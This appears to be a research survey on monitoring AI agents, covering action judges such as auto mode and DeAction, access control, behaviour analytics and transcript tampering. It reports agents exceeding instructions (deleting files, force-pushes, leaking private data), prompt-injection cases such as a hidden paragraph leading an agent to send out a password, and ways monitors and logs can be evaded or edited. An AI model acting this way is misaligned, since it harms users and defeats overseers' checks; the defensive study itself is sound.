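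Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents on 16 tasks of this kind. When a search displayed one matching record but gave the total as two, 23 of the agents acted in more than half of their runs, compared with 6 when the search listed both records. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second record and then never acted. But if the search returned only the first match, with no hint of another, these models acted in at least 93% of runs. The transcript of such a run would look the same as if only one record existed, so an investigator would need the underlying records to find the error.

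Asking the user seems to help agents stay within their instructions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. However, the tasks in which agents chose to ask may have differed in other ways. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses. It overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off.

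Reviewing only the consequential steps requires somebody to recognise them, and deleting `.env.old` didn't look consequential because the file looked like rubbish. A company could treat any deletion without a backup as consequential, whatever the file is called. That rule wouldn't catch a series of steps that each look harmless but together produce an unsafe result, which is the other difficulty Jones and colleagues point out.

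## How accurately the match can be checked

An automated judge can miss an action that doesn't match the instruction or flag one that does. Researchers measure these errors with recall (the share of mismatches that the judge flags), precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and the false-positive rate (the share of matching actions that it flags). If mismatches are rare, a judge with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision, because even a small percentage of the matching actions can outnumber the mismatches.

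### DeAction on labelled actions

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on MisActBench, their set of 2,264 actions, of which human labellers marked 1,000 as mismatches. Of these, 562 followed malicious instructions on the screen, 210 did harm by accident and 228 were merely irrelevant to the task.

To collect the attacks, the researchers ran agents on four security benchmarks and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. Harmful accidents were too rare to collect this way, so a language model chose plausible ones from 13 templates, such as deleting a file, and the researchers inserted them into harmless runs. In one example, a user wants the subtitles from a video saved as a separate file. The altered run saves the subtitles and then deletes the video.

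Each judge received the instruction, the history, a screenshot and the proposed action, and had to decide before the action ran. The best results for DeAction came with GPT-5.1 Thinking as the underlying model:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of labels of each kind. InferAct infers the intended task from the agent's actions and compares it with the request. The comparison of the three tools somewhat favours DeAction, because Ning and colleagues had to adapt InferAct and Task Shield to work with screenshots and used only the part of Task Shield that checks the agent's output.

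The balance of errors depends on the model. With the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, DeAction caught 86.4% of mismatches, but its precision fell to 73.4%. With the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, it caught 63.3%, and its precision was 80.1%.

DeAction was best at detecting attacks, catching 90% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, compared with 74% of the harmful accidents and 68% of the irrelevant actions. For mismatches without an attacker, it caught 72.5% in the runs with inserted mistakes and 66.5% in the others, so the inserted mistakes may have been slightly easier to catch.

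Some errors came from wrongly predicting an action's effect. In one case, DeAction predicted that a click on a word processor's toolbar would change the formatting, but the click opened the print dialog.

Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant alongside three working agents, and let it return an action for correction up to three times. For the attack test, they chose 50 tasks with planted instructions that had fooled agents most often in earlier work.

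| Agent | Successful attacks, without and with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60%, 6% | 42.9%, 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42%, 4% | 26.0%, 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32%, 2% | 39.0%, 39.6% |

The drop in successful attacks is large for all three agents. The differences on ordinary tasks are less reliable, because Ning and colleagues took the scores for the agents without DeAction from a public leaderboard instead of repeating those runs.

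Across both tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and in 78% of those cases the agent then proposed an action that DeAction accepted. The researchers don't report human labels for the flagged steps, so the share of false alarms is unknown. It could be large, since DeAction also flagged about 16% of steps in the ordinary tasks, where nobody was attacking the agent. Because the agent could try again, these flags probably did little harm, but DeAction's checks added about seven seconds to each step.

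### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports error rates for a classifier that many people already use. The classifier is a language model that decides, in the user's place, whether to allow an action. It reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and most other actions. Auto mode allows some tool calls without review, including file reads and edits inside the project folder.

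The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool outputs so that hidden instructions can't reach it. In the injected invoice run, the classifier would receive the clerk's request and the text of `combine.py`, because the call that wrote the file includes that text as an argument. It wouldn't receive the white paragraph, but it could still recognize the problem, because sending a password to an unfamiliar address clearly isn't part of making a spreadsheet. If the upload code had come with the installed package, the classifier would have only an install command and a harmless-looking script to judge.

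Removing the tool outputs also means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks only the calls that the first flagged, using written reasoning.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
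|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

In an overeager action, the agent pursues the user's real goal but goes further than the user authorised. Anthropic collected its 52 examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and actions that people missed might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

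The classifier's main weakness is in matching the action to the instruction. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

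This weakness is much worse when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts that deliberately left the target, reach or risk of the work unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which are never sent to the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, for example, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

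Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Together, the two results suggest that this kind of judge has no single error rate, because its accuracy depends on how clearly the user has set the limits.

How accurately the match can be checked also depends on whether the user's messages really come from the user. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) measured which unnecessary tool calls a safeguard would allow if an agent proposed them. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's letter and adjust the rent payment, which should become 1,200. Auto mode allowed that amount and blocked payments of 0 and 0.01. An amount such as 1,300 would be a harder test, because only the letter shows that it is wrong, and the classifier doesn't receive it.

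Sharma and colleagues normally put the proposed call in the system prompt, which the harness's developer controls. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. A judge should allow such calls if the message is a genuine request. But the Nx malware put its own text in the same place, and a classifier that compares actions with that text could find a perfect match.

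### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a controlled comparison with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they rejected. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

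The study is strong evidence of the prompt fatigue that South and colleagues describe. It is weaker evidence about auto mode's overall accuracy, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, and a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers might also have been more careful with their own files. And the commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode missed 11% of them, but we can't assume it would miss the same share of overeager actions, which can look like normal work.

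Anthropic reports a newer miss rate from tests in which Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

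Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier facts about the computer's state, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. An upload command that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public, and the text of the command may not show whether it is.

The other evidence in the August post is harder to interpret. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode.

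In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, the attacks succeeded against those models only 0.09% of the time on average. The test therefore mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks, and it could hardly have measured what the classifier added.

Codex has a similar judge, which reviews only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the judge refused seven of the other 720. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by the main types of prompt injection.

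It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms. Past approvals are poor labels for testing a judge because people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts.

### Uber's detector in tests and in use

Auto mode and auto-review judge actions before they run. Uber's ADR detector examines sessions after its sensor has collected them. GPT-4o screens every session and passes on those that look suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 then investigates them and can inspect an MCP tool's source code, look up known attack methods and consult company policies.

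Li and colleagues give the detector the agent's recorded reasoning and tool results as well as the user's prompts and the tool calls. The added information could help the detector trace the injected upload back to the white paragraph, which auto mode's classifier can't do. But it also lets an attacker's text reach the detector, and Li and colleagues list attempts to influence it among the risks.

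They tested the detector on ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks based partly on Uber's experience, with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. A task involved 28.5 tool calls on average. The detector found 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms, while three other detectors found between 8 and 17 attacks and raised between 30 and 40 false alarms. The results varied greatly by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Detected |
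|---|---|
| Gaining access and running malicious actions | 13 of 19 |
| Abusing permissions | 1 of 5 |
| Getting around security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 |

Permission abuse includes an agent using broader access than its job requires. This is probably hard to detect from tool calls because each call is technically allowed. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but detecting only one of them is a poor result for the type of attack that most resembles an agent exceeding its instructions.

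Some of the missed attacks were screened out by the first model and never reached the second. When Li and colleagues sent everything straight to the second model, recall rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, but there were two false alarms, costs rose 29% and results were slower. Removing access to the tools' source code instead lowered recall to 57.1%. The detector evidently relies on knowing what a tool does, beyond what appears in the call.

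On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, the detector found all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks.

The results in production look much worse. Uber's analysts labelled 34% of the alerts as true and malicious, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false. Most of the true but non-malicious alerts came from Uber's own security staff testing its defences, and many of the false ones came from long sessions with large codebases.

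However, the 49% is a share of alerts, while the zero on ADR-Bench is a share of harmless tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how many alerts the detector raised, but if it raised 100 a day from Uber's 10,000 daily sessions, the 49 false alerts would come from about 0.5% of sessions. At that rate, a detector would have about a 28% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, so equally accurate detectors could easily produce both results.

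ADR-Bench and the Uber deployment also differ in what they contain. Attacks make up 14% of the benchmark and cover 17 techniques in a planned mixture. At Uber, real attacks are very rare, and the most common true alerts concern exposed credentials. Li and colleagues add that many of the false alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts then cleared, so they aren't quite the same as wrong verdicts on benchmark tasks.

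The production figures also can't show how many attacks the detector missed, because analysts labelled only the alerts. The 67% recall comes from the benchmark alone, and recall in production could be higher or lower depending on the mix of real attacks.

Uber had better precision on a narrower task, detecting credentials in prompts. The hook that does this uses fixed text patterns and a measure of how random a string looks. It flagged 212 suspected credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. But an action that exceeds an instruction usually lacks the kind of recognisable form that a password has.

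### Rare mistakes and frequent false alarms

When bad calls are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked calls are harmless. Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is bad, and auto mode's classifier misses 17% of bad calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as it did in March. Out of a million calls, it would catch 83 of the 100 bad ones and block about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the calls it blocked would be bad.

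In general, if *p* is the share of bad calls, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Assumed share of bad calls | Bad calls in a million | Caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

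Existing studies don't provide the real value of *p*. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and attributes 10.2% of the failures it found to agents doing more than the developer had requested, but this is a share of failures, not of tool calls. Qu and colleagues measured how often agents overstep, but on tasks designed to tempt agents into it. Anthropic found 52 overeager actions but doesn't say how many calls it searched.

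A million calls isn't many for a large company. If Uber's sessions were as long as the tasks in ADR-Bench, 10,000 sessions a day would produce a million calls in about three and a half days.

Whether 4,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how they are handled, so the same classifier could be good at blocking actions but useless as a source of alerts. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the person. If each alarm instead went to a security analyst and took ten minutes, the 4,083 alarms would take about 680 hours of work.

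Anthropic would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 1/48 of the current level, without missing any more bad calls, for half of its alarms to be correct when one call in 10,000 is bad. DeAction would fall much further short of that target. At its best precision on MisActBench, 89.9%, it flagged about 7% of harmless actions, which would mean about 68,000 false alarms in a million actions. That precision depends on a test set in which 44% of actions are mismatches.

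### Judging effects instead of commands

A judge could avoid some of these errors if it had information about what a command did to the computer. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive a record of which files and connections a command opens. DeAction has only what appears on the screen, and ADR has what the harness recorded, including tool results. AgentSight gives its second model a trace that includes system effects, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure that model's error rates.

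*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with a tool called Caper. Before a shell command takes effect, Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command in the container with the network turned off. It records the system calls and compares the files before and after. It then sends a language model a short report listing changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reads of credentials. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

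In the injected invoice run, the report on `python combine.py` would include the credential file and the attempted connection, even if the code responsible had come with the installed package.

To test this advantage, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but with a harmless tool. A judge with only the request and the command has no way to tell the two apart. The researchers gave the same approving model different evidence:

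| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed effects, but they left the model so uncertain that it still blocked most of the safe twins. Observed effects removed nearly all of these false alarms, which are the most important kind of error when bad actions are rare.

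Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, and the share of these dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The comparison is fair because the classifier and Caper used the same OpenAI model, and the agent used the same Z.ai model in both tests. But the 62.7% doesn't describe auto mode as Anthropic runs it, because neither model was Anthropic's.

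The gain was smaller on SABER, a more varied benchmark of 682 coding tasks, where harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The two benchmarks probably differ in how much the judge has to understand the request. Secretly deleting a protected file is wrong under almost any request. When Wu and colleagues gave the model only the command and the observed effects, without the user's request, harm fell to 1.0% and the model blocked no safe twins. Observed effects can show what a command did, but in less obvious cases a judge still has to decide whether the user wanted it.

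A malicious script could also pass a trial run by detecting the container and doing nothing harmful there, or by delaying its damage until after the trial. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who tries this. Caper checks only shell commands, so it wouldn't examine an MCP call that marks the clerk's invoices as paid. It couldn't safely test that call either, because restoring a container on the laptop doesn't undo a change on the accounting company's server.

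## Whether the action fits the user's role

Suppose the clerk types, "Add everyone's March salary from the payroll file to the spreadsheet." The agent finds the file on a shared drive, copies the salaries and reports that it has finished. This breaks the company's rule that accounts clerks can't see payroll data, but a judge that compares actions with instructions would probably approve, because the agent did what the clerk asked.

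A role is the job a person holds in an organisation, here accounts clerk. Authority is what the organisation lets the person do in that job. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes authority as the operations and binding decisions open to someone, the resources they apply to, and any approvals they need. A job title alone doesn't determine a person's authority. In the paper's banking example, a case handler can make payments directly in one system but in another can only request them for a separate reviewer to approve.

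An action can be within the clerk's authority whether or not the clerk asked for it:

| | Within the clerk's authority | Outside the clerk's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk asked for it | The agent reads the twelve invoices and saves the spreadsheet | The agent fetches the payroll file |
| The clerk didn't ask for it | The agent also marks the invoices as paid, which the clerk does every week | The agent sends the bank-portal password to an outside address |

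The agent did what the clerk asked with the payroll file, so the problem lies with the request or the company's permissions. With the paid invoices, the clerk had the right to make the change but hadn't decided to. Agents can overstep like this without an attacker. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their instructions in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious injections.

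The two steps of the theft in the injected invoice run fall into different cells. The clerk uses the password file for bank uploads, so opening it is within the clerk's authority, but sending the password to a stranger is not. A monitor that checked only the role would approve opening the file, and one that checked only the instruction would approve the payroll request.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) requires both kinds of check. It treats an action as secure only if the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, the action serves that objective, the command came from an authenticated source, and the flow of information respects permissions. The last condition comes closest to checking authority. It relies on a graph of who may access what, which Siu and colleagues adapt from ordinary access control. The graph will be too permissive if the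 company's access rules are.

### What access control can and can't settle

Access control is the set of rules that determines which accounts may use which computer resources. Many companies assign permissions by role. If the permissions matched each role exactly, the payroll request would fail, whatever the clerk typed.

But people often keep permissions after they stop needing them. Perhaps the clerk covered for a payroll colleague last spring and nobody removed the access. The clerk may have forgotten this access, but an agent searching the shared drive for salaries would find the file and open it.

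*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes letting an employee's AI assistant inherit the employee's access to documents, so that the company can reuse its existing rules. The paper also calls for least privilege, meaning that the assistant should be able to do only what a limited delegation justifies. Inheritance alone doesn't achieve that. If a clerk with access to thousands of files gives the assistant an invoice job that needs only twelve, the assistant can still open the rest. It can also mark the invoices as paid, even if the job doesn't call for it, because the clerk needs that permission for other work.

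This excess won't appear in a log of what the agent did. In the clean run, the agent never accessed the payroll file, but it could have. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore recommend that evaluations also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible. A setting can change which effects are possible. Codex has three permission modes, and *AuthorityLens* measures authority separately for each configuration because the modes can differ fundamentally.

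### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler, a program that turns code into software a computer can run, destroyed the billing records of a computer-sharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

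Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. The user couldn't overwrite the billing file directly, but the compiler could do it for them.

Whoever wrote the white paragraph exploits the clerk's agent in the same way, because the agent has access to the clerk's password file and they don't. The payroll request is different, because the agent is using the clerk's permissions on the clerk's behalf. The agent would become a confused deputy if it ran under a shared account with more access than the clerk has. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 paper from a company that sells software for spotting unusual behaviour, reports that agents which work across company systems often use such service accounts, and that several people may share one agent. Any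 of them could then use the agent to get data that their own accounts couldn't open.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example with more steps. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but can't detect that the request came from text in an e-mail.

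Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

For the invoice job, the harness could give the script capabilities for only the twelve PDFs and one new spreadsheet. The script then couldn't open the password file, whatever the white paragraph contained. Capabilities wouldn't prevent the payroll request, because the clerk could use their leftover access to hand over that file as well. Somebody would also have to work out which capabilities a vague request needs. Hardy's compiler didn't have this problem because its users named the file.

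### What a monitor needs to know about the person

To flag the payroll request, a monitor needs the clerk's current job from the company directory and a policy on which jobs may use payroll data. If the policy doesn't cover the case, a baseline of what other clerks do would also help, though a company with only one clerk won't have one. If none of the other nine clerks has opened the payroll folder all year, the request is unusual enough to ask about.

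The user's role has to come from the directory, because a prompt can contain a false claim of authority, as one did in the Nx attack.

Uber has come closest to testing the policy part. The detector in its ADR system can consult a store of company rules. Each rule lists its risk areas, the roles it affects and the conditions for enforcing it. When Li and colleagues reran their benchmark without the store, recall rose from 0.667 to 0.675, a difference of less than one of the benchmark's 42 attacks.

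Li and colleagues explain that most of the attacks broke obvious security rules, so the detector could recognise them without looking up a policy. The benchmark includes some actions that are wrong only because company policy forbids them, but Li and colleagues don't report how many, or how many depended on the person's role. The result is therefore weak evidence that role policies are useless. It still isn't encouraging, because the detector caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions even with the store available.

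A simpler reason for the small effect may be that the detector has no data on the user's role. Li and colleagues don't list the user's job among the data that Uber's sensor collects, and a rule that applies only to certain roles can't help much without that information.

The production results suggest that knowing the user's role matters. Uber's own security testers, whose job includes making agents misbehave, set off many of the system's alerts, so Li and colleagues conclude that it needs to model "user personas". A command that downloads a program and immediately runs it may be part of a tester's exercise, but it is cause for concern on an accounts clerk's laptop.

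A persona shouldn't exempt testers from monitoring, because an attacker who stole a tester's account would also be exempt. A narrower rule could exempt a named exercise on certain machines until a certain date.

### Behaviour analytics for agents

Security companies already sell products that learn how each employee normally behaves and flag departures from it. In 2026, several extended these products to agents.

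Exabeam usually needs about 14 days of activity before it can compare an agent or a user with a baseline, although some of its rules work immediately. An agent that exists for only a few hours never gets a baseline. Exabeam describes its coverage of agents such as Claude Code as fragmented, because one task may use several credentials and each appears in the logs as a separate actor. Coverage is better when an agent has its own account. But that account has no job role of its own, so the monitor also needs a record of whom the agent is working for. Exabeam is still exploring how to import that relationship from company directories.

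CrowdStrike (2026) announced Agent Insider Threat Detection on 4 November, for release in the fourth quarter. It learns the normal behaviour of each agent and its owner and flags deviations even when nobody has broken a rule. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice. The agent uses a real login, so security tools record an authorised user doing an authorised task. Comparing the payment with normal behaviour might also miss the error, because paying a regular supplier is normal.

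Microsoft's Insider Risk Management compares an agent's activity with indicators and behavioural baselines, then combines the results into a risk score, according to a Microsoft employee in a product discussion (Microsoft, 2026). One policy automatically covers agents hosted on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's services for building agents, according to *Insider risk management for risky agents*. For other policies, administrators need to add each agent explicitly, as they would a user, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*. An agent that runs in the clerk's terminal under the clerk's account has no separate identity to add, so its actions would presumably count as the clerk's.

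None of these materials gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. CrowdStrike and Exabeam describe baselines built from an agent's or user's own past, and neither describes comparing a clerk with other clerks. Without that comparison, if the clerk's agent regularly used leftover permissions to open the payroll file during the first two weeks, the product could learn to treat this as normal.

### Who receives the information

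A clerk who is allowed to read a document may still have no legitimate reason to send it to a particular person. Suppose one supplier asks the clerk to confirm its total, and the clerk tells the agent to reply. If the agent attaches the whole spreadsheet, it reveals what the company pays the other suppliers, and checking the clerk's access to the spreadsheet would not reveal the problem.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity covers such cases. In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, what it is about and the terms on which it is sent.

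*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether agents follow such norms. It uses 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each scenario has an ordinary request, a recipient, items the agent must share and items it must not. No attacker is involved. Some scenarios put private items next to relevant ones, some leave the request vague, and in others the right choice depends on who the recipient is.

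In the main test, 15 agents received the contents of the apps as text and wrote the message or calendar entry. On average, they leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Being good at the task didn't make an agent discreet:

| Agent | Shared everything required | Leaked a forbidden item | Refused or deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
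| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 kept its leakage low partly by refusing. Among the scenarios it attempted, it leaked in 32.4%.

Goel and Gurevych also had the two Claude models operate the apps on screen in 50 scenarios. Many runs reached the step limit before the agent sent anything. Among the runs that produced a message or entry, Opus leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet in 8 of 10. In one run, a user asked Opus for a status update for a colleague, Nora, and it sent her the entire to-do list, including reminders about the vet and the plumber. In another, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three of the user's direct reports into an update for a peer. The user, as their manager, could presumably read that information, but the peer's role gave no reason to receive it.

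Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with a search that favoured those in which other agents leaked, so these rates don't estimate how often agents leak in offices. They read the results as a ranking of agents and warn that norms vary between organisations. A company that wanted to use such a test would have to write its own lists of what each recipient may receive.

In tests with three models, telling the agent to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing cut leakage among attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of tasks whose output included everything required from 63.2% to 86.3%. Using a separate model to remove sensitive items from finished drafts also cut leakage, but the share with everything required fell to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task and deleted necessary items too. A monitor whose only information is that a document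 contains salaries would probably make the same mistake when a payroll manager sends the document to the company's accountants.

### Unusual but legitimate work

Role baselines can flag legitimate work just because it is new. If an auditor asks for ten years of invoices, the clerk's agent may read thousands of files that nobody on the team has opened before. Agents also let people attempt work they couldn't do before, such as querying a database, so departures from the baseline should become more common. Exabeam's detections include a user's first successful use of an agent's tool and first creation of an agent, either of which could simply mean that the user is learning.

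Because agents vary their steps from run to run, a baseline that tracks individual steps could also flag routine jobs. CrowdStrike's product adds an agent's risk to its owner's risk score, so an agent that strays from its task could make its owner look suspicious even if the owner did nothing wrong.

Exabeam usually gives a single deviation little weight. It opens a case only when several detections within a set period together pass a risk threshold. This should filter out isolated oddities, but the audit job could trigger several detections at once because it involves unfamiliar folders, a high volume of reads and perhaps a new tool.

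A company can reduce the harm by choosing a milder response. For example, the monitor could send the clerk's manager a request to confirm the audit job and store the answer with an end date, for use in later alerts about the same work. Many companies already prefer something like this to automatic blocking. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 38% said actions outside an agent's scope require human approval, 24% said they must be logged, and 11% said they block them automatically. The Paypers reports that Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey. The Cloud Security Alliance counts an agent as outside its scope if it exceeds its task, authority or access, so the answers don't show whether companies treat a breach of the instruction differently from a breach of the role.

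Relying on written policy alone would avoid penalising people for doing something new, but it would miss problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. If the company had never written down that clerks may not read payroll files, and the clerk's old permission still worked, a comparison with other clerks might be the only sign that anything was wrong. That would be a good reason to ask the clerk about the access, but not to block the clerk's work or start a disciplinary case.

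## Protecting the record from tampering and misuse

Before a company questions the clerk about the payroll file, it should make sure nobody could have altered the record. It also has to decide who may read the record, because a record detailed enough to explain the agent's actions contains whatever the clerk typed.

### Why a transcript is weak evidence

The harness saves its transcripts in the clerk's home folder, and the agent's commands run under the clerk's account. `combine.py`, any malware running under that account, and the clerk can therefore all edit the transcripts. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this. Elastic makes its hook log readable only by its owner, but on a Mac the owner can still change the file before the collection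 program sends it.

A transcript can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-agent, a research harness that accepts one tool call per model reply. When the model sent three calls at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent left out replies it had rejected for this or one other reason. Each transcript looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 untouched records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

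Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal a change. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked three models and a panel of people which records someone had altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

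The researchers made the changes hard to spot, so clumsier edits would probably be easier to detect. But an attacker who edits a transcript has good reason to be careful.

### Gaps in collection

Elastic's hook lets the agent carry on if the logging script crashes. Cursor has a stricter option that blocks the action, but then a bug in the script would stop people's work. With Elastic's choice, a missing log entry could mean that the agent did nothing, that the script failed or that someone removed the hook. Elastic looks for machines that stay active while their agent events stop, and suggests checking the log against an inventory of machines with the agent installed. Both methods can reveal a machine that has stopped logging agent events, but neither can detect the loss of an individual event.

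A company can also manage the settings centrally. Claude Code then fetches them at startup and every hour, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, which calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device the company doesn't manage, a user can get around them without administrator rights. By default, if the fetch fails, Claude Code usually continues with the last copy it saved, or without these settings if it never received any. A company can require a fresh copy at every start, but then nobody can start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable.

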